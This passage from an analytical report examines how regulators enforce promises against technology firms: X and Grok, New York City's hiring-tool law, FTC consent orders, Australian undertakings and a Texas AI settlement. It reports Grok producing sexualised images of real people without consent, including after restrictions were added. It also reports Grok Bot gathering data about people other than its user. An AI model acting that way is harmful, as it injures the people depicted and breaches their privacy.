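| Early January | Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator | Demanded an explanation from X | Fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and court orders to block a service |
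| Early January | European Commission | Told X to keep its internal records on Grok until at least the end of the year | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| 9 January | X | Limited image-making through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers | |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked Grok | Control of internet access |
| 12 January | Ofcom | Opened a formal investigation into X | As above |
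| 14 January | California's attorney general | Opened an inquiry, and two days later sent a letter demanding that xAI stop | A lawsuit |
| 14 January | X | Announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photographs to show real people in revealing clothing | |
| Mid-January | Philippines | Blocked Grok | Control of internet access |
| 21 January to 1 February | Philippines, Malaysia and Indonesia | Restored access after assurances from the company | A new block |
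| 26 January | European Commission | Opened a formal case under the DSA | As above |
| 3 February | ICO | Opened investigations into X and xAI | Fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| 17 February | DPC | Opened an inquiry into the images | Fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The DPC's new inquiry covers whether X had a lawful basis for using people's data in this way, built privacy into the product, and assessed the risks beforehand (Data Protection Commission, 2026). None of these questions depends on which posts X used for training in the summer of 2024.

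### Did the restrictions work?

X's first change was weak because anyone willing to pay could still make sexualised images, so X was in effect selling the feature. The second change applied to subscribers too. According to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, Ofcom called it a "welcome development" but continued its investigation.

Later tests showed that the second change was incomplete. Reuters reported in February that Grok still produced sexualised images of people on request, even when the user said that the subject had not consented. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) repeats this finding. The Reuters tests are the best independent evidence available, because the journalists tried the product instead of relying on the company's description. They can't show how often ordinary users got such images, or whether X later fixed the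 problem.

The European Commission had been more trusting. When it opened its case in late January, it saw no need for immediate action because X had repeatedly adjusted Grok's filters, according to heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*. The Asian governments also restored access based on assurances. Any of these authorities could have run a test like Reuters's, using photographs of adults who had agreed to take part, and published the results before accepting the company's word.

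Ofcom planned a behavioural audit of X and Grok for February and March, in which its researchers would use accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert. If repeated, such an audit can detect both restrictions that fail and restrictions that X later removes. But in its October update, Ofcom did not say how often Grok had produced illegal images.

The update did describe one repair. Ofcom had found that, under specific conditions, accounts without a completed age check could see pornography that X was supposed to block for them. X corrected this immediately after Ofcom raised it. This is the clearest change that Ofcom has credited to its investigation, but according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had started the case.

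Ofcom then set aside the parts of its investigation about protecting children from harmful content, without deciding whether X had broken those rules. It continued the part about illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material. Setting the other parts aside is a sensible use of limited staff, but it also means X avoided a finding by fixing a fault after the regulator had discovered it. A company that expects this treatment has less reason to look for faults itself.

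Many chatbots also fall partly or wholly outside Ofcom's powers. Britain's Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with one another, searches the web or produces pornography, as Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains. In February Ofcom decided that xAI, which develops Grok, was outside the scope of its investigation. Ofcom could therefore hold X responsible for images on its platform more easily than xAI for a tool that makes them.

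By early December 2026, neither Ofcom, the European Commission nor the DPC had announced a fine over the images. In October, nine months after beginning its investigation, Ofcom had not issued provisional findings, though it hoped to publish another update before the end of the year. On 3 December, Vergnolle described the Commission's case as still undecided. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect that week, and she questioned whether Europe needed a new ban more than it needed to enforce its existing rules.

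### Why X moved

One explanation is that X changes its behaviour only when it could lose access to a country or pay a large fine. The events of 2024 fit this well, since X refused the DPC's requests but gave way in court. The more serious restriction of January 2026 fits too, since X announced it after two countries had blocked Grok and Ofcom had opened an investigation that could end in a fine of 10 per cent of worldwide revenue.

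The details of that restriction also point to legal pressure. Worldwide, X stopped Grok's account from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, but it blocked the creation of new images of real people in such clothing only where those images were illegal. A company worried only about its reputation would have had little reason to vary the restriction by country.

The word "only" is harder to defend, because X introduced its first restriction before any country had blocked Grok and before Ofcom had opened a formal investigation. It also fixed its age checks after Ofcom pointed out the fault, without waiting for a penalty. However, the first change achieved little, and the second was probably cheap. X made both after hearing from a regulator that could impose heavy sanctions, so these cases can't show how it would respond to a regulator without such powers.

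A fine already imposed is different from one that a company fears. On 5 December 2025, weeks before the flood of images, the Commission fined X €120 million for deceptive design, poor advertising transparency and insufficient data access for researchers, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*. In July 2026 it approved X's plan to comply with EU rules, as MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports. The fine may have helped bring about the plan, but it did not make X careful about Grok in the weeks before the images appeared. The paper mills responded to fines for the same kind of violation that they might commit themselves, whereas X's fine gave little indication of how the Commission would treat a chatbot that undressed people.

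A second explanation is that X acted because of publicity and the businesses it depends on. Journalists and campaigners exposed the images first, and the DPC says it began talking to X after the media reports. Publicity therefore probably influenced X at least indirectly, by prompting regulators to act. Publicity alone would probably not have been enough, because Grok's users, like the customers of nudify services, wanted these pictures. xAI had advertised a "spicy" mode for making videos.

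The expected reputational loss, R, could be negative if notoriety attracts users or investors. French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, according to a Le Monde article that Vergnolle cites. The suspicion is unproven, but it shows why a regulator cannot assume that naming a company will harm it.

Business partners could do X more damage than bad publicity. On 9 January three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. Neither company publicly did so that month, but such companies usually apply pressure in private, so it is hard to judge how much X feared them. Removal would have worked much like a government block, but could have covered most of the world's phones at once. Under British law, Ofcom can also ask a court, in the most serious cases, to order payment companies and advertisers to withdraw from a service.

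The two explanations overlap, because losing an app store or a payment company is another way of losing access. The sequence of events fits a fear of such losses better than embarrassment alone. But the events of January all happened within about two weeks, with several authorities, journalists and politicians acting at once, so no one can tell how much of the change each caused.

### A smaller provider in Australia

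The British nudify company that restricted access for Australians after eSafety's formal warning in 2025 had a much simpler choice than X. Its product was undressing people, so the only adequate fix was to stop offering it, and by leaving one country it lost only the customers there. For X, image editing was one feature of a large platform. X could alter the feature, charge for it or limit it by country, and any of these would let it tell regulators that it had acted.

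The warning also recorded a breach, so the company had no reason to hope that the regulator would agree with it. In December 2026, eleven months after Ofcom opened its investigation, X could still hope that Ofcom would find in its favour. A regulator may get a quicker response from a modest finding made within weeks than from a very large penalty that may come in a year or two. The Australian case is only weak evidence for this, because eSafety had also threatened the company with a penalty.

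In both cases, some of the companies' new limits applied only in certain countries. The nudify company stopped serving Australians, but the warning did not require it to change its product for anyone else. X still allowed some images in countries where they were legal. A national regulator can count either result as a success for its own residents, but a person in Sydney is still exposed if a stranger abroad uploads her photograph.

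### Commitments on hate and terrorism

During the Grok investigation, Ofcom also accepted voluntary commitments from X on illegal hate speech and terrorist material. In May 2026, X agreed to targets for reviewing users' reports, one of which sets a 48-hour limit, and to send Ofcom figures every quarter for a year (Ofcom, 2026). It also promised to block British access to accounts reported for illegal terrorist posts if it determines that banned terrorist organisations run them. Ofcom said these commitments were separate from the Grok case (Figueiredo, 2026).

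Unlike the 2024 undertaking, these commitments include figures a regulator can check. X met its speed targets in the first quarterly report, but Ofcom remained concerned about how effectively X was removing illegal posts, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*. Moderators can review a reported post within 48 hours and still make the wrong decision. X supplies the figures itself, so Ofcom would need to check a sample of decisions to know whether faster reviews are making the platform safer.

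A target can also be too narrow. X met the speed target it had promised, but Ofcom wanted the illegal posts to disappear. That is harder to promise because people disagree about what is illegal, and harder to measure because nobody has a complete count of such posts.

### A promise about one practice

The limits of the 2024 undertaking became clearer in November 2026. X's AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered information about people other than its user, and X had used some of it to train AI models. The DPC called this a serious concern and asked X to stop. X suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which relays a POLITICO report.

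As in 2024, X had trained its models on personal data before the DPC was satisfied with the protections. But the earlier undertaking concerned public posts that X had processed during twelve weeks of that year. It did not apply to information gathered by an agent two years later, so X could comply with it fully and still cause the DPC much the same problem.

X yielded more easily the second time, apparently without the DPC having to go to court. After the 2024 case, X may have thought the DPC was more likely to sue. If so, that case had a deterrent effect beyond the terms of the undertaking. The data may also have mattered less to X, or the DPC's two open inquiries may have given X a reason to avoid a third. But the DPC still had to discover the practice, and by then X had already used some of the data.

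A broader promise would name the type of conduct and apply to future products. The DPC obtained something closer to this from several technology companies on 4 December 2026. They had planned to train AI models on private messages that agents and similar tools could read, but committed not to, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026). The commitment should cover emails as well as direct messages, and the people who write to a user as well as the user. The companies made it before the training had begun, which is when the DPC prefers to intervene. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes the DPC's supervision of AI companies as voluntary and meant to influence products before they process anyone's data.

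These commitments have weaknesses too. The DPC did not name the companies, so neither users nor journalists looking into a suspected breach can tell which company promised what. The DPC says it will work to ensure the companies keep their commitments, but it has not said how it will inspect what goes into their models. It also said its talks were unfinished on other issues, including how to handle sensitive data such as health records.

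Companies have good reason to resist broad obligations. In June 2026 X was asking the US Federal Trade Commission to end a wide-ranging privacy order from 2022 that X said blocked its AI work, according to Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026). X may be exaggerating, but a company has little reason to seek release from an obligation that doesn't burden it. By contrast, the undertaking on twelve weeks of posts has probably placed almost no burden on X since it deleted the data.

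In 2024 the DPC could have asked for a term between these extremes. For example, X could have promised not to train any AI system on a new category of European users' data until it had given the DPC a risk assessment and all users a way to refuse. That would have left open whether consent was necessary, so X could have signed it without conceding the main legal argument. The term would probably have covered Grok Bot. It would not have covered the sexualised images, because those depended on what Grok was allowed to produce, and nobody drafting a promise about training data would have had a reason to mention them.

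## New York City's law on automated hiring tools

Local Law 144, New York City's law on automated hiring tools, is close to the opposite of soft enforcement. The city can fine employers for every day of a breach, but it often can't tell which employers are breaking the law. Ireland's data regulator, by contrast, knew that X was training Grok on people's posts.

### What employers must do

The City Council passed the law in 2021. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) twice delayed it while writing the detailed rules, and began enforcing it in July 2023. It covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, rank or classify people who apply for a job or a promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if it meets three conditions, which DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises. It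 must:

- hire an independent auditor every year to test the tool for bias by sex, race and ethnicity
- publish a summary of the results on its website
- tell candidates beforehand that it will use the tool, and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most often selected group. If a tool passes 30 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 21 / 30, or 0.7. American employment lawyers generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. The employer must disclose the bias, but pressure to reduce it would have to come from embarrassment, lawsuits and wary applicants.

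Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one job advertisement or one applicant, which greatly affects the total.

### The search for audits

For the study *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might.

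| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both. Most of the sample came from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses. The researchers also drew it from a list to which they had added employers already known to have published audits, which probably made the 5 per cent figure too high for companies of this kind. But the students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices sent only to applicants. They also missed at least two audits, which were found by emailing the employers.

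Other counts were similarly low. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a study by Lara Groves and colleagues that found 19 published audits in the law's first six months. By September 2024, a crowd-sourced list of audits covered 25 companies, two of which had since taken their audits down, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

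The published audits were also suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that the Cornell team collected were below 0.8, but auditors told Groves and colleagues that many of the tools on the market, and possibly most, fall below that level. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had removed an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, and did not reply when the researchers contacted it.

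An employer with a bad audit result has good reason to hide it, because a rejected applicant or the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) could use it in a discrimination case. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a tutoring company that paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle an EEOC claim that its software rejected women over 55 and men over 60. The city's audits do not test for age bias, but the settlement gives an idea of what a discrimination claim can cost. For an employer with a biased tool, the gain from breaking Local Law 144 can therefore be much larger than the price of an audit.

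### Why a missing audit proves little

The law applies only if a tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement, so the study does not show that 95 per cent of the employers were breaking it. Under DCWP's rules, a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way.

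Two employers can therefore buy identical software and have different duties, because recruiters at one give the score more weight. Outsiders cannot see how much weight recruiters give the score, and each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. The researchers call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law. The employer may not use such a tool, may use one but consider it outside the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have posted the audit where it is hard to find on its website. It may also have never heard of the law, or be hiding a bad result. Software could search thousands of websites for audits, much as the ICO tested cookie banners, but it could not identify which employers needed one.

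Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One of the other three said it used automated tools elsewhere but, because of the law, did not use them for New York jobs. The law changed this employer's behavior, possibly with a large effect on applicants, but produced no published audit. Low numbers of audits may therefore reflect some employers avoiding the tools because of the law, as well as many breaking it.

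*Null Compliance* recommends applying the law to any tool that reduces applicants' data to a score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. It also suggests that employers file their audits in a common public database. If both changes were made, an official who knew an employer used a particular product could check the database and treat a missing audit as a breach.

### Two complaints in two years

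DCWP mostly waited for people to complain. But applicants often don't know that software has scored them, and they can't know whether a recruiter gave the score more weight than their experience. DCWP told Columbia News Service in September 2024 that it had received no complaints about the law. It received only two between July 2023 and June 2025, both presumably after that statement.

People may have made other complaints that DCWP never received. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a critical review of DCWP's enforcement in December 2025. The Comptroller's auditors had phoned 311, the city's information and complaints line, with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was referred back to the employer accused of breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement,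 NYC Promises Improvements*.

DCWP checked 32 companies without waiting for complaints and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data and methods, and how companies had published the results. Nobody had proved these violations, and one company could account for several, but the gap is still hard to explain by differences of opinion. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which has the expertise to judge a statistical audit.

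This should have been the easiest part of DCWP's job, because all 32 companies had published audits and researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had already listed them. DCWP had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP rarely took enforcement action and did not follow up to check whether employers had fixed the problem. It is unclear whether DCWP fined anyone or only sent warnings. Without follow-up, it would have had no evidence of whether its warnings worked.

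### What the city promised

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. The shortage of resources may be real, but because DCWP seldom looks for breaches, its failure to find them is weak evidence that companies are complying.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to route and track complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools in its investigations. The demonstrations could be especially useful, because an official who watches a recruiter use a tool can see how much the score affects the recruiter's decision.

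But DCWP declined to research why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding breaches nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found. Those refusals probably matter more than the promises, because handling complaints better achieves little when only two arrive in two years.

*Null Compliance* says the law does not let DCWP investigate on its own initiative, whereas the Comptroller's auditors concluded that it could but rarely did. If the auditors are right, the city could detect more violations without changing the law.

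The city's approach may have begun to change in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given DCWP more money and staff, and that the agency has a new research and analytics division. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing city laws.

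Employers now have more reason to expect an investigation, and the law firm WilmerHale advises them to list their automated hiring tools. But most of the initiatives the firm highlights concern prices, subscriptions and customer service. By early December 2026, DCWP had apparently not announced a fine under Local Law 144. It is also unclear whether more employers have published audits. The city keeps no central register, so someone would have to repeat the Cornell search to find out.

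DCWP could start by writing to each employer in the Cornell sample to ask whether it uses an automated tool, which one, and how recruiters use the score. Employers would have some reason to answer, because WilmerHale says the commissioner can issue subpoenas and may first approach a company with a request for information. The letter would not penalise anyone, but the answers would give DCWP the information it needs to fine the right employers.

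### The expected fine

If the city counts one violation a day, an employer that uses a tool for a full year without an audit could owe up to $547,500 at $1,500 a day, or $182,500 at the lower rate of $500 a day. Most managers would take either sum seriously if they expected to pay it.

Nobody knows how many employers are breaking the law, so suppose there are 1,000. DCWP's review found one problem during the two years that the Comptroller examined. If it catches one of the 1,000 employers every two years, each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being the one caught in a given year, or 0.05 per cent. The expected fine is then

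0.0005 × $547,500 ≈ $274 a year

At the lower rate it is about $91. If an audit costs $20,000, an employer that cares only about money will not buy one.

A $20,000 audit would be worth buying only if the chance of a $547,500 annual fine reached about 3.7 per cent a year. DCWP would have to catch about 37 of the 1,000 employers every year. If it kept catching one every two years, the city would have to raise the maximum fine to $40 million a year, or nearly $110,000 a day, to deter employers as much.

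The guess about the number of offenders has little effect on the result. With only 100 offenders, the expected fine would be about $2,700, still far below the cost of the audit. The definition of a violation matters much more. If the city could fine an employer separately for each applicant, an employer that screened 100 people a day could owe up to $54.75 million a year. Even a 0.05 per cent chance of owing that much would raise the expected fine to about $27,000, more than the cost of the audit. But the city would have to persuade a court to accept that reading of the law, and be willing to impose a fine that large for a missing document.

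These figures are also calculated as if every offender were equally likely to be caught, which makes the law look stronger than it is. All 32 companies that DCWP reviewed had published an audit. An employer that published nothing was probably less likely to be caught than one that published a flawed audit, because officials had no audit to check.

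## Consent orders and undertakings followed over years

A regulator that has settled with a company already knows what went wrong and what the company promised to do about it, so it has an easier job than New York City, which has to find employers it has never dealt with. In the United States these promises often take the form of a consent order, a binding order whose terms the company negotiates with the regulator. Many run for 20 years, long enough to see whether companies keep their promises after the regulator has moved on to other cases.

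### Rite Aid's 2010 order

In 2010 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid settled with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) after journalists found labelled pill bottles and job applications in open dumpsters behind its pharmacies. Rite Aid paid $1 million to the federal health department in a parallel settlement, according to the FTC, but paid the FTC nothing. Under FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation* (2010), the company had to:

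- run a written security programme for personal information, with at least one employee accountable for it
- choose suppliers that could protect the information, and require them by contract to do so
- hire an independent professional to assess the programme after a year, and then every two years for 20 years
- keep documents about its compliance, including any that cast doubt on it, and show them to the FTC on request.

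Rite Aid had to send the FTC only the first assessment and could keep the later ones in its own files unless the FTC asked for them.

In a complaint, the FTC alleged that Rite Aid had violated the order since at least 2017 (FTC, 2023). According to the complaint, the company gave personal information to more than 420 suppliers in that time. It assessed many of them by telephone without keeping proper records, failed to reassess others, and signed contracts with few or no security requirements. Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

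| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2010 | The FTC issues the order |
| 2012 | Rite Aid starts using facial recognition |
| 2017 or earlier | Rite Aid starts breaking the order, according to the FTC |
| January 2020 | By this date, one outside assessor has told Rite Aid that it is not consistently rechecking suppliers |
| 2020 | Rite Aid stops using facial recognition |
| January 2022 | By this date, another assessor has reported the same problem and several more |
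| December 2022 | The FTC demands Rite Aid's records on its suppliers |
| December 2023 | The FTC sues, and Rite Aid settles |
| March 2024 | The FTC replaces the 2010 order |

The FTC sued 13 years after the order and almost four years after an assessor had described one of the main problems in writing. The outside audits did find the problem, but the auditors reported it to the company responsible, and the order did not require anyone to tell the FTC. It is unclear when the FTC first saw the reports.

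### Facial recognition in the stores

The FTC's best-known accusation against Rite Aid concerned its use of facial recognition, not a breach of the 2010 order. According to the FTC, the company used the technology in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. The software compared customers' faces, captured on camera, with a database of at least tens of thousands of people and alerted staff by phone when it found a match. Most alerts told staff to approach the person and ask them to leave.

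The software made thousands of false matches. In about eight months it produced more than 5,000 alerts in stores over 100 miles from the one that had added the face to the database. One entry set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores within five days. Staff searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. They also called the police about a Black woman after the software matched her to a picture that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

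About 80 per cent of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60 per cent of the stores with facial recognition were in other areas. The company did not test the software's accuracy before using it. Staff were supposed to record the outcome of every alert but failed to do so for about two thirds of them, so Rite Aid could not have calculated the software's error rate.

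The 2010 order covered Rite Aid's biometric records, but only required the company to keep them secure. Rite Aid could have complied fully and still thrown innocent customers out of its stores, so the FTC had to charge the company's use of facial recognition separately, as an unfair business practice. X's 2024 promise about Grok's training data was similarly narrow.

An internal Rite Aid presentation on expanding the programme listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance". The FTC says the company stopped using the technology only when it learned press coverage was imminent. Rite Aid said it had stopped before the FTC began investigating the technology. Both statements can be true, and together they suggest that the prospect of bad publicity, R in the deterrence formula, ended the programme while the company was already under a 20-year order.

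### What the FTC added in 2024

The FTC's new order of March 2024, *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*, banned the company from using facial recognition in its stores and on its retail websites for five years. Rite Aid had stopped using the technology more than three years earlier, so the ban could only prevent it from starting again. The order also gave the company 45 days to delete the customers' photos and videos, along with any data, models or algorithms derived from them. Rite Aid had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury.

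Rite Aid would have to test any other biometric surveillance system, or facial recognition after the ban, before use and at least once a year afterwards. It would have to run the tests in realistic conditions, measure the error rate, and check whether it differed by race, sex, age or disability. Every month it would have to remove pictures that had caused two or more wrong matches. It could not use a system without sound scientific evidence that the system was likely to be accurate. It would also have to answer customers' complaints in writing within about five weeks.

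The FTC also tightened the security audits. It could now reject the company's choice of assessor. The assessor could not rely mainly on the word of Rite Aid's managers and had to report whether the company had closed earlier gaps. Each year the chief executive or another senior manager had to certify that the company had corrected or disclosed to the FTC every serious breach it knew of. If the 2010 order had included this requirement, a senior manager would have had to fix the supplier problems, disclose them or sign a false statement.

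Two weaknesses remained. Rite Aid still had to send the FTC only the first assessment unless the agency asked for more. The outside assessor would examine only information security, so Rite Aid would test its own biometric systems and report the results to its own board.

The FTC's settlement with Rite Aid included no fine. An FTC spokesperson told Retail Dive that a 2021 Supreme Court decision had removed one of the agency's best tools for obtaining money. That only partly explains the lack of a fine, because the decision concerned money recovered for consumers. The FTC had a separate power to seek civil penalties when a company broke an FTC order, at that time about $50,000 per violation. It may have thought a penalty pointless because Rite Aid had filed for bankruptcy two months earlier.

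Rite Aid went bankrupt again in 2025 and closed its last stores that October, 19 months into the new 20-year order, so there is no way to know whether it would have lasted.

### Facebook and Twitter

Facebook and Twitter paid penalties for breaking their promises to the FTC. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, but it can seek penalties if the company violates an order it is already under. Signing an order therefore raises the penalty (S in the deterrence formula) from roughly zero to a potentially very large sum.

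A 2012 FTC order required Facebook to get users' consent before sharing their data beyond their privacy settings, and to have its privacy programme audited every two years. In 2019 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking the order, partly by letting apps collect data about users' friends, and of misleading tens of millions of people about facial recognition. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 per cent of its 2018 revenue. The audits had given little warning. In 2017 the accounting firm PwC judged the privacy controls effective for a period when Facebook already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained users' data.

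Twitter's 2011 consent order followed security failures that let hackers take over accounts. From 2013 to 2019, Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to protect their accounts, but also used them to target advertising. In 2022, three years after the practice ended, it paid a $150 million penalty, about a dollar for each of the more than 140 million people who had supplied the information.

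The threat of a penalty therefore did not stop either company from breaking its first order. The penalties that followed had a clearer effect on spending than on conduct. Meta, formerly Facebook, said in 2023 that it had spent $5.5 billion on its privacy programme since 2019. Also in 2023, the FTC accused it of breaking the strengthened order too, which Meta disputed. There is no comparison group to show how much worse either company would have behaved without an order. But the two cases suggest that a large S is not enough when a breach can go unpunished for years.

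### How Australian undertakings work

Researchers have studied negotiated promises most closely in Australia, where the competition regulator (ACCC) has accepted court-enforceable undertakings since 1993 and the financial regulator (ASIC) since 1998. A company under investigation offers written promises, often to compensate customers, improve its training and pay for an outside expert to check the results. If the regulator accepts, it normally drops the case and puts the undertaking on a public register.

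A court can enforce the promises if the company breaks them, as with eSafety's undertakings. Workplace safety law in most of the country goes further and makes breaking an undertaking an offence, with a maximum fine originally set at A$250,000 for a company. The regulator can also revive the prosecution that the undertaking replaced.

Christine Parker's *Restorative Justice in Business Regulation?* (2004) examined how the ACCC used undertakings. Parker argued that an undertaking can repair harm and change how a company is run, which a fine by itself does not do. She also warned that regulators could use the threat of court to extract promises no judge would have ordered. In *Regulator-Required Corporate Compliance Program Audits* (2003), she cautioned that these audits could become a ritual. An auditor can confirm that a company has a compliance manual without finding out whether its staff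 follow it.

Parker and Vibeke Nielsen later surveyed 999 large Australian businesses for *Do Businesses Take Compliance Systems Seriously?* (2006). Most had only partly implemented a compliance system, often half-heartedly. Businesses that had faced ACCC enforcement tended to have done more. This is modest evidence that enforcement, including undertakings, changes how companies organise themselves. But the businesses described their own systems, and the survey could not show whether they broke the law less often.

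Marina Nehme, whose work concentrates on ASIC, examined how little protection a company has when it negotiates with the authority that might otherwise sue it in *Enforceable Undertakings: Are They Procedurally Fair?* (2010). *The General Deterrence Effects of Enforceable Undertakings on Financial Services and Credit Providers* (2018), by Nehme and colleagues, reports that people in the industry said competitors' undertakings influenced their own firms. Like the British officials' praise for reprimands, this is evidence of what people say deters them, and it does not include a count of violations.

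Workplace safety should offer better measurements of whether undertakings work, because injuries are easier to count than misleading advice. Richard Johnstone and Michelle King studied Queensland's undertakings in *A Responsive Sanction to Promote Systematic Compliance?* (2008). Companies typically agreed to introduce a safety management system and have an outsider audit it. Johnstone and King thought this could affect more of a company's management than a fine would. But no published study appears to have compared later injuries at companies that gave undertakings with injuries at similar companies that were prosecuted. Some safety regulators accept undertakings only from companies with a reasonable record, so a simple comparison would make undertakings look more effective than they are.

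Regulators have not produced the missing evidence on whether undertakings improve compliance. Australia's National Audit Office reviewed ASIC's undertakings in 2015 and found that ASIC generally managed them well but had not assessed their effect on compliance.

### The Hayne Royal Commission

The strongest criticism of undertakings came from a public inquiry into misconduct by Australian banks, insurers and pension funds, led by the former High Court judge Kenneth Hayne. In his September 2018 interim report, Hayne found that ASIC rarely went to court. Misconduct more often led to an apology, a slow compensation programme and long negotiations over a press release or an undertaking that might acknowledge only that ASIC had reasonable "concerns". Hayne argued that negotiating the consequences of breaking the law encourages companies to think obeying it is optional. In his final report, he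 told ASIC to start each case by asking whether a court should decide the consequences.

ASIC had a reasonable defence. A negotiated outcome can compensate customers sooner than a trial and, unlike a fine, can put an outside expert inside a bank. Suing a large bank is expensive and uncertain, and the maximum penalties were low until Parliament raised them sharply in 2019. ASIC also accepted much of the criticism and adopted a "why not litigate?" policy. It soon met the risks it had described when it lost a major case over Westpac's home loans in 2019 and the appeal in 2020.

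Hayne's case studies show that misconduct was widespread during years of negotiation. ASIC had litigated too rarely for the studies to show whether litigation would have prevented it.

The record of Commonwealth Financial Planning, a bank subsidiary, supports both sides. The company gave ASIC an undertaking in 2011 over poor investment advice. ASIC later found that, from 2007 to 2015, it had charged thousands of customers for annual reviews it could not show it had carried out. As at Rite Aid, one kind of misconduct continued while the company was under supervision for another.

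In April 2018 the company gave a second, stricter undertaking. It had to prove by a fixed date that it had repaired its systems, with a statement from senior management and a satisfactory report from an outside expert, or stop charging the fees. It missed the deadline of 31 January 2019, and within days ASIC announced that the company had to stop charging them. ASIC did not need to sue or prove new misconduct, because the company had already agreed to this consequence.

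### Hospital software in Texas

Pieces Technologies, a Texas company, sells AI software that summarises patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000 summaries. Texas attorney general Ken Paxton concluded that such figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces settled in September 2024 by giving an assurance of voluntary compliance, and paid no fine.

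The assurance lasts five years, though Pieces can ask the attorney general to end it early. It requires the company to:

- explain what any accuracy figure in its advertising means and how it calculated it, or hire an independent auditor and advertise only what the auditor's findings support
- make no misleading claims about its products' accuracy or how it tests them
- tell hospitals about the products' known limitations and the ways staff could misuse them
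- answer the attorney general's requests for information within 30 days.

The Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Voluntary Compliance* requires court approval for an assurance and lets the attorney general reopen the case at any time. An assurance is not an admission of guilt, but breaking it is prima facie evidence of a violation, so a court will presume the company broke consumer law unless the company shows otherwise. Penalties under that law can reach $10,000 per violation.

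Texas and Pieces Technologies immediately disagreed about what they had signed. In the announcement, Attorney General Paxton said that companies that are not open about their products' risks put "Texans' safety at risk", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Pieces replied that the assurance did not mention safety and concerned only how it reported hallucination rates, according to Alder, editor of The HIPAA Journal. The company added that the industry had no standard way of classifying such errors.

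The lack of a standard is a real difficulty, but Pieces had chosen to advertise very precise figures. If doctors check n summaries and find no severe error, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. To support a rate below 1 in 100,000, they would have to check about

3 / 0.00001 = 300,000 summaries

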